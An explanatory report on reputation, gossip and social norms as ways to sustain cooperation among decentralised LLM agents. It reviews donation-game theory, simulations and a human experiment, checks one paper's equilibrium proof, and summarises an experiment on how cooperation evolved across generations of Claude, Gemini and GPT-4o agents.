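# Cooperation among decentralised LLM agents: gossip, reputation and resistance to exploiters

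## Why helping strangers needs reputation

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, reads a situation, keeps a memory and chooses actions or messages. Different people and firms run such agents, and the agents may have to deal with one another. For example, a buyer's agent may haggle with a seller's, or one company's coding agent may ask another company's for a fix. Often one agent could help the other at little expense. An agent that has already worked out the fix can share it using a few seconds of computing and save the receiver an hour. But the owner who pays for those seconds gets nothing back, at least not immediately, so in the short run each agent serves its owner best by accepting help and giving none.

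Research on cooperation among decentralised LLM agents asks how these agents can keep helping one another when no authority makes them. One answer, from biology and economics, is reputation. Agents tell one another how third parties behaved, and they help those who have helped others. The theory is older than language models, and most of it was written with people in mind. Its simplest version has a serious flaw, and fixing that flaw creates another difficulty, which gossip is meant to address.

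### The donation game

Theorists model the problem as the donation game. One player, the donor, can cooperate by giving another player, the recipient, a benefit b at a cost c to the donor, where b is larger than c. If the donor defects by refusing to help, both get zero.

Suppose helping gives the recipient b = 5 points and takes c = 1 point from the donor. A donor ends with −1 if it helps and 0 if it refuses, regardless of who the recipient is or how the recipient has behaved before. Now suppose two agents each get one turn as donor to the other. Each ends with 4 points if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, it ends with −1 and the other with 5. An agent therefore earns one more point by refusing, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, each ends with 4 points fewer than if both had helped.

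Repeated interaction can make helping worthwhile. Suppose the same two agents meet repeatedly, with a probability w of another exchange after each one, and each stops helping if the other refuses. This is direct reciprocity, in which each agent helps because its partner helped it. Two agents that keep helping each earn 4 points per exchange over an average of 1/(1 − w) exchanges. An agent that cheats at the start earns 5 points once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore better when 4/(1 − w) exceeds 5, or when w exceeds 0.2. For other payoffs, the threshold is c/b.

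Direct reciprocity needs a one-in-five chance of meeting again when b = 5 and c = 1, and strangers in a large group do not have it. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund (1998) simulated a population of 100 and drew 125 random pairs per generation, so each player had 2.5 encounters on average. With 4,950 possible pairs, two players who have met have about a 2.5 per cent chance of meeting again in the remaining 124 draws, an eighth of what direct reciprocity would need. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that limited memory makes direct reciprocity harder still in medium-sized and large groups, because each player has to recall its last dealings with every partner. Software can store more than people can, but a record of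 its own past dealings does not help an agent with a partner it has never met.

### Help for those who have helped

In indirect reciprocity, the return for helping someone comes from a third party. I help you because you helped others, and somebody else will help me because I helped you. This only works if strangers can learn something about one another's past.

In Nowak and Sigmund's model, each player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one each time the player helps and falls by one each time the player refuses. Each player also has a strategy, a number k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. In one run, each act of help added b = 1 to the recipient's payoff and took c = 0.1 from the helper's. The population began with a random mixture of strategies, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations every player used k = 0, the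 strictest strategy that still helps newcomers.

A stripped-down version of the model gives an exact condition. Let a player's image be good if it helped on its last turn as donor and bad if it refused. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the image of the recipient in front of it, and let donors give unknown recipients the benefit of the doubt. Consider an agent in a population of such discriminating donors. If it refuses now, it saves c. It then carries a bad image until its next turn as donor, and since chance makes it donor or recipient equally often, it can expect in a long game to be a recipient once in the meantime. On that occasion it loses b with probability q. Refusal therefore costs qb and saves c, and helping pays only if

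q > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, a donor must know the recipient's reputation in more than one encounter in five (q > 0.2). Nowak and Sigmund also derive that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). This minimum is 1.5 rounds if donors know every recipient's reputation and 9 if they know a quarter of them, and it grows without limit as q falls towards 0.2. A longer game can therefore make up for scarce information, but only while q stays above 0.2.

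Several of their other results show limits to this cooperation. It can establish itself only if a minimum share of players discriminate. It is also less common in larger groups. When about ten randomly chosen players watched each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100, because ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100. When new strategies could arise by mutation, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Players who help everybody do as well as discriminating players when there are no defectors, so their numbers drift upwards. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them and take over.

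### The trouble with justified refusal

Image scoring counts acts of help and ignores who received them, so an agent can damage its reputation by refusing to help a defector. Suppose agent A, which has always helped, meets B as a donor. B has refused everyone it has met, and A helps only those who help, so A refuses. This is called justified defection. Next, A meets C, another cooperative agent, which knows only that A refused on its last turn. C therefore sees A as bad and refuses to help it, which damages C's own reputation and gives the next agent it meets a reason to refuse C.

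Worse, A has no reason to make the sensible decision. If A helps B, it loses one point but protects its image. If A refuses, it keeps the point but loses its next benefit of 5 points with probability q. A therefore does better to help B whenever q is above 0.2. Image scoring depends on that same condition, so the incentive that makes agents help also makes them help defectors, who then prosper.

Nowak and Sigmund recognised that a player who punishes low scorers by refusing to help them lowers their own score. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, treats this as the central dilemma of the theory. He lets donors choose a recipient from the whole group, or choose no one, so they can avoid defectors without having to refuse them. This produces almost complete cooperation in his model. Others kept random pairing. *Social norms and group-bounded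 indirect reciprocity* cites work by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd, who showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to give help they meant to give.

The usual fix is a better social norm, a rule that assigns a reputation to an action, given who did it to whom. A first-order norm, such as image scoring, depends only on the action. A second-order norm also depends on the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's previous reputation. Under simple standing, the mildest second-order norm considered here, the only wrongful act is refusing to help a recipient in good standing. Stern judging, defined in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), is stricter because helping a bad recipient also earns a bad reputation. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada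 and Nakai, 2017) proposes a norm called staying, under which observers draw no conclusion from how a donor treats a bad recipient.

| Norm | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
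| Staying | good | bad | as before | as before |

Under any of the last three norms, A can refuse to help B and keep its good reputation. C knows that B is bad, so it still helps A. A also has an incentive to refuse B, since it saves a point and loses nothing.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for every norm that could keep cooperation going and resist invasion by defectors. Each norm pairs a rule for action with a rule for assessment. With two possible reputations, there are four combinations of donor and recipient. A rule for action specifies whether to help or refuse in each combination, so it can take 16 forms. A rule for assessment covers both actions in each combination, which makes eight cases and 256 possible forms, so there are 4,096 pairs of rules. *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006), which followed up a 2004 paper, identified eight that meet both conditions. Under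 all eight, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. They differ over conduct towards bad recipients. Assessment always depends on more than the action, but for two of the norms, simple standing and stern judging, the action and the recipient's reputation are enough.

In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) fully described the stable norms, allowing for several kinds of error, and again found the leading eight. Their proof covers public assessment, in which the whole population shares one opinion of each member. This is a large assumption, because C excuses A only if C also thinks B is bad.

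### When observers disagree

Suppose C misread an earlier encounter and wrongly believes that B helps others. When A refuses B for good reason, C marks A as bad and refuses A at the next opportunity. An onlooker who thinks well of A now has grounds to condemn C. A disagreement about B can therefore spread to A and then to C, even when every agent is honest and applies the same norm.

How readily disagreement spreads depends on the norm. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about B will always disagree about A too, once A has either helped B or refused to. If A helps, the observer who thinks B is good approves of A and the other disapproves. If A refuses, the observer who thinks B is good disapproves of A and the other approves. Under simple standing, both observers approve of A for helping B, so they disagree about A only if A refuses.

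Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, measured the damage by simulation. They used b = 5, c = 1 and a population of 50 players, each keeping a private list of who was good and who was bad. Players saw each encounter they were not part of with probability 0.9, and anyone who learned of the donor's action misread it with probability 0.05. Each of the leading eight strategies competed against players who always help and players who never do, and players tended to copy whoever earned more.

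Most of the eight norms collapsed. Four of them, including simple standing and stern judging, were in use less than 1 per cent of the time, and defectors prevailed for almost all of the rest. These four norms give a bad player a good reputation for refusing to help another bad player, so when defectors are common, they gain good reputations by refusing to help one another. Observers following these norms mistook between 31 and 50 per cent of defectors for good players. Stern judging was the worst at telling players apart and ended up assigning reputations at random. A fifth norm, judging, survived half the time, but its followers came to regard everyone as bad and helped nobody. Two more were present roughly a quarter and a third of the time, in cycles with defectors.

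Only one norm, consistent standing, did well in the contest, with 89 per cent. It requires a good donor to refuse a bad recipient and two bad players to help each other. Even so, cooperation under it rarely passed 65 per cent. When everyone followed the norm and saw every encounter, cooperation fell below 70 per cent once observers misread more than one act in twenty. Hilbe and colleagues attribute this drop to slow recovery, because a single disagreement does eventually resolve under this norm, but so slowly that new errors occur first.

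The players in these simulations never talk to one another. Hilbe and colleagues point this out and suggest that norms that fail when information is private may support full cooperation once players share and discuss what they know.

### How gossip restores agreement

In this literature, gossip is a message about a third party's conduct, sent either to everyone (public gossip) or to chosen listeners (private gossip). Theorists had long assumed that reputations are shared because gossip spreads quickly, but they had not shown how gossip produces shared reputations or how much of it is needed. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) shows both.

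The model's population contains unconditional helpers, unconditional defectors, and discriminators, who help recipients they consider good. After each round of donation games, every player privately judges every donor based on how that donor treated one randomly chosen recipient. Players then gossip in one of two ways. In the first, players repeatedly consult a random peer and adopt that peer's view. In the second, each player consults one designated source with probability Q and adopts that source's view. Players alternate between judging and gossiping until reputations settle.

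The designated source reduces disagreement between players. If 80 per cent of players privately regard an agent as good, two players who judge independently disagree about that agent with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent. If each consults the source with probability 0.9, both do so in 81 per cent of cases and then always agree. They can disagree only in the other 19 per cent, so the overall probability of disagreement falls to about 6 per cent. Kawakatsu and colleagues prove that gossip among random peers has the same mathematical effect as a designated source, with each length of peer gossip corresponding to a value of Q. A group can therefore reach the agreement it needs without a designated source.

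Gossip in this model changes the average reputation of discriminators, but not that of unconditional helpers or defectors. This is because discriminators act on their own opinions of other players, and observers consider those acts justified only if they share those opinions. Kawakatsu and colleagues give a formula for the minimum amount of gossip at which this effect makes cooperation stable. That minimum depends on the ratio of benefit to cost, on the norm, and on how often players misjudge an act, fail to carry out an intention or garble a message. Biased gossip can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the direction and strength of the bias.

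Besides talk, Kawakatsu and colleagues list other remedies from earlier work: observers can take the donor's point of view when they judge, interpret doubtful acts generously, score reputations on a finer scale than good and bad, or rely on an institution that broadcasts reputations. Plotkin's laboratory later found another, which Lab Manager reported as "look twice, forgive once". Observers look at several of a person's acts and overlook some of the bad ones, which is enough to sustain cooperation in the model.

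### Gossip among people

*Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) tested whether people respond to gossip as the theory supposes. It recruited 265 Americans online to play a public goods game, a group version of the same temptation. Each member of a group of four received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters doubled the account and divided it equally, so each point contributed returned half a point to the contributor and two points to the group as a whole. Participants played four rounds and never met the same partner twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. Some could send free notes about their current partners to those partners' next groups, some could pay one point to take three points from another player, some could do both, and some could do neither.

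Participants contributed an average of 7.4 points a round when they could gossip and 6.4 when they could not, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The effect on earnings was clearer. Participants earned 64.3 points over the four rounds with gossip and 55.9 without (p = 0.002). The option to punish produced no significant overall rise in contributions and reduced earnings from 65.0 to 55.2. The effect of gossip also carried over to a later game in which nobody could gossip. Participants who had earlier been able to gossip entrusted 7.9 of their 10 points to a stranger, compared with 6.4 for the others, and when strangers trusted them they returned 40 per cent of the money, compared with 32 per cent.

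The experiment by Wu and colleagues supports a moderate effect of gossip on people in short games, but it has several limitations. They had planned 20 sessions of 16 people but were 55 participants short, so the experimenters filled the empty places themselves, playing a fixed strategy. Gossip was free, which favours it over punishment. Participants could not shun a free rider or choose whom they played with. Wu and colleagues also concede that part of the gain might come from being able to communicate about anything, not from gossip in particular. The experiment also does not isolate the process the theory describes, in which a donor learns a recipient's record, judges it by a norm and then helps or refuses.

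### What can be central and what need not be

A group of LLM agents is decentralised when no authority watches everyone, keeps official scores or assigns actions. The models above show how easily a model can assume a centre without anyone noticing. The original image-scoring model has no central authority, yet every player knows every other player's exact score, as if the group shared a scoreboard. The models behind the leading eight make a similar assumption. Hilbe and colleagues point out that in these models a single observer witnesses each encounter and tells everyone else the outcome, so all opinions match.

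A reputation system involves observation (who sees what an agent did), scorekeeping (who stores the record) and judgement (who decides whether the record is good). Each of these can be centralised without the others. In the experiment of Wu and colleagues, the software showed all members of a group what each had contributed, so observation within the group was complete and reliable, but nobody kept official scores and each reader drew conclusions from the notes alone. A marketplace for LLM agents could log every transaction in one ledger and let each agent judge the entries by its own standards. Cooperation suffers most in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, where all three are private.

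Gossip moves information between agents without a centre, but it can carry either an observation or a judgement. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, players pass on judgements, and a listener adopts the speaker's opinion. The notes in the human experiment mixed the two. One participant wrote to the next group that a player "only donated half their amount" and added "Probably kind of a jerk". A listener who receives the observation can apply its own norm and ask who the recipients were and whether the refusal was justified, while one who receives only the judgement has to take over the speaker's norm and mistakes. LLM agents gossip in ordinary language and can send either kind, so the wording of a message affects whether listeners come to agree and whether what they agree on is true.

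## When public reports make cooperation pay

Most of the theory so far describes players with fixed habits, where the habits that earn more become more common. A language model can also reason about where its choices will lead. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent that looks ahead and cares only about its own payoff would help a stranger because of what others will later hear about it. The paper analyses four versions of the donation game and concludes that such an agent refuses if it knows which round is the last, or if only the recipient learns what it did. The agent can have reason to help if everyone sees what it does or hears about it through public gossip.

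### The repeated game

Each round of their game pairs the agents at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. Agents switch roles every round. No pair meets twice, which rules out direct reciprocity.

The horizon is how long the game lasts. It is finite if the number of rounds is known and infinite if there is no known end. The discount factor, γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one round later. With γ = 0.5, 5 points are worth 2.5 now if they come in the next round and 1.25 if they come in the round after that. γ can also stand for the chance that another round takes place, as it does in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares several ways to make cooperation rational for LLM agents. A game then lasts 100 rounds on average with γ = 0.99 and two with γ = 0.5.

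An infinite horizon strictly requires an endless supply of agents. Agents that give in odd rounds only meet agents that give in even rounds, so a closed group of 100 runs out of new pairs after 50 rounds, and its agents can calculate when the game will end. The infinite-horizon results therefore suit very large groups, or groups that newcomers keep joining.

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, this must hold after every possible history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce. This requirement rules out empty threats. If agents help only because they fear punishment, but the punishers would lose by punishing, a far-sighted agent has no reason to believe the threat. When γ is below 1, it is enough to test single departures, in which an agent breaks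 its strategy once and then returns to it. If no single departure benefits the agent after any history, a longer series of departures won't either.

### Two cases where refusal wins

Suppose everyone knows that the game has ten rounds. A donor in round 10 has no later rounds to consider, so it refuses, however good the recipient's record is. A donor in round 9 can expect to receive nothing in round 10, whatever it does now, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues conclude that universal defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when the horizon is finite, even if everybody sees every action. Gossip cannot change this, because no donor in the last round would act on it. The argument assumes that all agents reason this way and expect the others to do so.

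Zhu and colleagues' second result concerns an infinite horizon with private observation, where only the recipient learns what the donor did. The recipient never meets that donor again and nobody else knows, so they reason that the donor's choice does not affect its future. Refusing saves the donor c, so defection is again the only equilibrium.

That reasoning leaves out one way a refusal can come back to the agent who made it. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) describe contagion, a scheme Kandori proposed in which a player who has been cheated goes on to cheat everyone else. If A refuses B in the first round, B refuses C in the second, C refuses D in the third, and in the fourth D may be the donor who refuses A. In an infinite population the chain will almost never reach A, and in a closed group the game has a last round, so backward induction applies. Zhu and colleagues'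 conclusion therefore holds in their game, but it does not carry over to a market where a limited number of agents keep meeting the same partners.

### The value of a good record

Now let everybody see every action, with no known end. Zhu and colleagues use a strategy called grim trigger: everyone helps until somebody refuses, and from then on nobody helps anyone. An agent whose turn it is to give can look forward to paying c now, receiving b in the next round, paying c in the round after, and so on. The value of helping is

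−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

With b = 5 and c = 1, this comes to about −0.5 at γ = 0.1, zero at γ = 0.2, 2 at γ = 0.5 and about 198 at γ = 0.99. Refusing is worth zero, since all help then stops. Helping is therefore at least as good whenever

γ ≥ c/b.

The ratio c/b was also the threshold for the probability of meeting the same partner again and for the probability of knowing a recipient's reputation. In all three cases, an agent gives up c now for a later benefit b, and has to multiply b by the probability of receiving it or by the weight the agent gives to the future.

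Grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Before any refusal, each agent does better by helping. After a refusal, everyone else refuses for ever, so an agent that helps loses c and gains nothing. But the equilibrium is fragile, because one accidental failure to help ends all cooperation. Suppose a group of 100 has 50 donors per round, and each donor fails to deliver its help 1 per cent of the time. The chance of a round without failures is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so cooperation ends after two or three rounds on average.

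Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, both here and with public gossip. If no donor pays attention to records, a good record brings no benefit, and an agent that starts helping loses c and gets nothing back. Zhu and colleagues say this, and Tewolde and colleagues make the same point about all the mechanisms they study. At γ = 0.99, a group may settle where each donor's prospects are worth either 198 points or zero, and in neither case can an agent do better by changing only its own behaviour. Cooperation is possible when γ ≥ c/b, but experiments are needed to find out whether language models achieve it.

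### Checking the gossip proof

In the gossip version, only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, and the recipient then broadcasts a message to the whole group. Zhu and colleagues propose this strategy:

- As a donor, help any recipient that no message has ever reported for refusing. Refuse all others, for ever.
- As a recipient, report truthfully what the donor did.

Zhu and colleagues claim that these strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if γ ≥ c/b. The usual standard for games with public signals is a perfect public equilibrium, which *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) defines as one where play after every public history is a Nash equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues also use public histories in their proof, so the test is the same in practice.

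The following check is this report's own, not a published result. An agent is marked if a message has reported it for refusing, and clean otherwise. The table gives a donor's prospects for b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, assuming all other agents follow the strategy and the donor does the best it can afterwards.

| Donor | Recipient | Strategy requires | Value of helping | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
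| Clean | Clean | help | 2 | 0 |
| Clean | Marked | refuse | 2 | 0 |
| Marked | Clean | help | −1 | 0 |
| Marked | Marked | refuse | −1 | 0 |

The strategy asks for the worse choice in the two middle rows.

Suppose a clean donor meets a marked recipient. If the donor refuses to help, as it should, the recipient truthfully reports the refusal and the donor becomes marked, so nobody will help it again. If it helps, it loses 1 point but stays clean and keeps all its later benefits. This is the problem of justified defection from the previous section in a new setting, and it makes the threat of ostracism empty. The proof covers clean donors but does not separate clean recipients from marked ones, so it misses this case.

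The other fault is that the strategy requires a marked donor to help a clean recipient, because it depends only on the recipient's record. The mark is permanent, so the donor gains nothing by helping. Zhu and colleagues write that a marked agent's future return is zero whatever it does, but a marked agent that follows the strategy and keeps meeting clean recipients loses c every second round and receives nothing. Its return is then −c/(1 − γ²), or about −50 points at γ = 0.99, so it does better to refuse everybody.

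The strategies as stated therefore do not appear to be subgame-perfect. They do form a Nash equilibrium, because nobody is ever marked while everyone follows them. But if one agent deviates once and the others keep following the strategies, marks spread fast, because each marked agent marks the next donor that rightly refuses it. In a very large group, a single refusal in round 1 leads to 2 marked agents after round 2, 3 after round 3, 5 after round 4 and 89 after round 10.

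### Refusals that leave no mark

Two changes remove both faults. First, a donor becomes marked only if it is clean and refuses a clean recipient, so a clean donor can refuse a marked recipient, save c and stay clean. Second, a marked donor may refuse everyone, so it no longer has to donate without getting anything in return.

Tewolde and colleagues use a rule of this kind to prove that reputation can support cooperation in subgame-perfect equilibrium. They trace the rule to Sugden's idea of standing. Under it, an agent loses its good label only if it fails to cooperate with partners who all had good labels. They tie an agent's action to its partners' labels. Read literally, this would make an agent with a bad label still cooperate with good partners, so the agent must also take its own label into account.

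Permanent marks leave one more difficulty, which shows up only when many agents carry them. Let p be the share of other agents that are clean. A clean donor facing a clean recipient can expect benefits in only a share p of its later turns as recipient, and it pays in only a share p of its later turns as donor. Helping is now worth

−c + γp(b − γc)/(1 − γ²).

With the usual payoffs and γ = 0.5, this equals 3p − 1, so helping is worthwhile only if at least a third of the others are clean. At γ = 0.99, it is enough for 0.5% of them to be clean. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to hold after every history, including one in which most agents have defected, so γ ≥ c/b is not quite sufficient when marks are permanent.

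Simple standing solves this as well, because a donor's latest act determines its reputation and only refusing a good recipient makes it bad. Suppose every donor helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, whatever its own reputation. A donor facing a good recipient can give up c and receive b in the next round, or refuse and receive nothing in the next round. Its next act as donor resets its reputation, so the choice has no later effect. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing exactly when γb ≥ c. A donor facing a bad recipient ends up good either way, so it does better to refuse and keep c. Neither comparison depends on how many agents are bad, so the condition that Zhu and colleagues state for public gossip is right, although their strategy does not establish it. The same argument applies to the staying norm of Sasaki and colleagues, since an agent that helps a good recipient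 keeps its good reputation at least until its next turn to receive.

This repair works only if listeners also learn from gossip whom a donor refused and what that recipient had done before. A public log in which every recipient signs its reports contains this information, if the reports are true and everyone interprets them the same way. Simple standing collapsed in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, where observers made errors and did not share their opinions.

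Tewolde and colleagues also compared records that cover only a partner's own past rounds with records that include the rounds of the partner's past partners. With the shorter records, they prove only a Nash equilibrium, in which threats need not be credible. Yet when they tested six language models in four social dilemmas, the longer records did not increase cooperation. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.32 with the shorter records and 0.23 with the longer ones. The margins of error overlap and the games were not donation games, so this is weak evidence that longer records reduce cooperation, but it suggests that models may fail to use the information the theory relies on.

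### Why a recipient would tell the truth

All of this relies on recipients reporting honestly. When only the offender suffers, as in the strategy of Zhu and colleagues, a recipient's report changes how others treat a donor the recipient never meets again, so its own payoff is the same whatever it writes. Zhu and colleagues therefore call honesty incentive-compatible, but this is true only in the weak sense that honesty does as well as lying. If sending a report takes even a little computing time, silence becomes the better choice. If agents can pay one another outside the game, accepting a bribe also becomes better than reporting honestly. With γ = 0.5 and permanent marks, a donor that has just refused would give up to 3 points to keep its record clean, and the recipient would gain by accepting any amount.

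Punishing the whole group makes matters worse. Grim trigger, in which one refusal ends all cooperation, works when everyone sees every action, but it fails when the victims have to report refusals through gossip. A recipient that has just been refused will be a donor in the next round. If it keeps quiet, cooperation continues, which is worth γ(γb − c)/(1 − γ²) to it, or 1 point at γ = 0.5 and about 197 at γ = 0.99. If it reports the refusal, it gets zero. It therefore hides the refusal, and a donor that foresees this can refuse safely.

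Ali and Miller found that when partners meet repeatedly, victims may keep quiet even if only the offender would be punished. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol meet in pairs at random times, and each chooses how much effort to put in. Higher effort benefits both partners but makes cheating more tempting. Players can conceal past encounters but cannot invent or alter them. If the rate of meetings equals the rate at which players discount the future, two players who rely only on their own relationship can sustain an effort of 1. If everyone had to reveal everything, the threat of losing both partners would sustain an effort of 2.

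When players choose what to reveal, the threat of permanent ostracism could still deter Ann from cheating at an effort of 1.25, as long as Bob would report her. But if she does cheat him, Bob gains more by keeping quiet. If he tells Carol, both shun Ann for good and drop to an effort of 1 with each other, which is worth 2 points to Bob in total. If he says nothing, Carol works at 1.25, and Bob can immediately cheat her for about 2.8 points. Ali and Miller prove that, because of this incentive to stay silent, permanent ostracism never earns players more than they could get by relying on each relationship separately.

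Forgiveness restores the motive to report. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can expect to work with her again, and cheating Carol would put that at risk. Ali and Miller show that temporary ostracism does strictly better than permanent ostracism when players are patient enough or the group is large enough. Their reason for letting marks expire differs from the earlier argument for simple standing, under which a single act of help restores a reputation.

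Who makes the report also matters. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies randomly matched players who choose which signals about their own past actions to disclose. In the prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently long-lived players almost always defect in every equilibrium. A long future normally makes cooperation easier, but it does not help here because players control their own records. In Zhu and colleagues' game, the recipient reports on the donor, which avoids this particular problem.

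Partners may conceal cheating even when both can report it. Ali and Miller consider partners who make simultaneous announcements to the whole community immediately after they act. Each is willing to reveal the cheating if the other is going to, but both would rather keep it secret, and they can do so if speaking is even slightly burdensome or happens in a fixed order. Ali and Miller credit a referee with a better scheme, in which partners sign and time-stamp a statement that they are about to meet and send it to a public repository before dealing with each other. Software agents could do this easily. Everyone then knows that the encounter took place, so silence about it looks suspicious and the partners have to disclose what happened. This only works if they can prove what each of them did. If the time-stamp is the only proof, the cheat and the victim both prefer to testify that all went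 well.

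## The donor game over generations: reputation from visible history

When a game has no known end, theory allows both universal help and universal refusal, so it cannot predict which one a group of language models will settle into. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this on three models. Their agents play the donor game, a version of the donation game. The poorer half of each group drops out, and newcomers learn from the survivors' strategies.

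### How a generation works

A group has 12 agents that all run the same model, and each starts with 10 units. In every round the software pairs the agents at random, one as donor and one as recipient, and they switch roles in the next round. The donor gives up any amount from nothing to everything it has, and the recipient receives twice that amount. The ratio c/b is therefore 0.5, up from 0.2 in the earlier examples, so cooperation is harder to sustain.

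Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent meets a previous partner, which would rule out direct reciprocity. This cannot be true with 12 agents and 12 rounds, because agents that alternate roles run out of new partners after six rounds. The error probably matters little, because the prompt contains no record of the donor's earlier encounters and so gives the donor little basis for repaying a particular partner.

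The prompt contains a short record of the recipient's past. In round 4, for example, a donor might read that recipient A gave 60 per cent of its units to B in round 3, that B gave 50 per cent to C in round 2, and that C gave 50 per cent to D in round 1. The record goes back at most three rounds and shows only the latest of A's own gifts. It includes B's conduct so that a donor can judge whether A had a good reason to give B little, as simple standing requires. Vallinder and Hughes also considered showing the full history, but the models they tried informally could not use that much information.

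Before the first round, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, which is included in all its later prompts. Each game lasts 12 rounds. Recipients in the last round have an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice, with every agent a final recipient once. The six richest agents, by average score over the two games, survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. This continues for ten generations. Only the strategy sentences pass from one generation to the next, and the model itself never changes.

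### What the three models did

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average number of units an agent holds at the end of a game. Gifts double and recipients can pass them on, so wealth compounds. If every donor always gives the same share, the rules produce these averages:

| Share given | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | about 5,400 |
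| 100% | 30,720 |

Giving 80 per cent instead of 50 per cent makes a group about 14 times as rich, so differences in wealth greatly exaggerate differences in generosity.

Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished well ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which finished ahead of GPT-4o, and only Claude clearly improved over the generations. The scales on the charts of individual runs go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o, which by the arithmetic above correspond to giving about 80, 55 and 20 per cent. In the best run of each model, the average share given rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. Multiplying gifts by 1.5 or by 3 did not change the overall pattern.

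### How the written strategies changed

Vallinder and Hughes print the strategy of one randomly selected agent from the first and tenth generations of each model. The first-generation Claude agent starts by giving 40 per cent and then gives the average of the three gifts in the chain, within limits of 10 and 70 per cent. The tenth-generation agent starts at 62 per cent. It then gives 76 per cent of A's gift plus 19 per cent of B's, 5 per cent of C's and a further 19 percentage points, within limits of 28 and 89 per cent. It also applies a special rule to recipients that gave less than 24 per cent, makes a small random adjustment, and schedules two increases later in the game.

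The larger weight on A's own gift changes A's incentives. If the next donor holds as many units as A does now, each extra unit A gives away brings back 0.67 units under the first-generation rule (the donor gives a third of a unit more, which is doubled) and 1.52 units under the tenth-generation rule. A therefore loses units by being generous under the first rule but gains them under the tenth. The additional 19 points also raise gifts from round to round until they reach the upper limit.

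However, that limit leaves room for exploitation. In a group where everyone else gives 89 per cent, an agent that gives only 64 per cent would still receive 89 per cent from the next donor, because the formula already reaches the limit. The agent would therefore keep more than the others.

The tenth-generation rule also does not excuse justified defection. Suppose A gave 30 per cent to B, and C had given 50 per cent. If B had itself given 80 per cent, the rule gives A about 60 per cent. If B had given only 10 per cent, A gets about 46 per cent. A is therefore treated worse for giving little to an ungenerous agent than for giving little to a generous one, whereas simple standing would do the reverse. Another tenth-generation Claude strategy comes closer to excusing justified defection. It adds 8 points if gifts along the chain are increasing and subtracts 8 if they are decreasing, which takes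 some account of how A compares with the agents before it.

When the chain was shortened to A's gift alone, cooperation grew less with Claude and did not grow with Gemini. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the longer chain may permit more complex norms, or may simply show agents how generous the rest of the group is. The averaging in Claude's strategies fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

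GPT-4o's tenth-generation strategy shows how a group can get stuck at low donations. The donation starts at 6 per cent, rises by 7 percentage points if anyone in the chain gave more than 50 per cent, falls by 4 if anyone gave less than 25 per cent, and is capped at 42 per cent. If everyone follows this rule, nobody gives more than 50 per cent, so the 7-point increase never applies.

### Why runs of the same model diverged

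Cooperation grew in three of Claude's five runs and failed in the other two. Several Gemini runs rose for some generations and then crashed, while all five GPT-4o runs declined. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum of generosity at the start. Claude's first generation gave 44 and 47 per cent on average in the runs that failed, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in those that succeeded. This fits a threshold, but the two least generous runs would be the two that failed one time in ten even if early generosity made no difference. The supplementary material includes ten more Claude runs with the same settings but doesn't compare their first-generation gifts in this way. A Gemini run costs 9 cents, so a much larger sample of Gemini runs, at least, would have been cheap.

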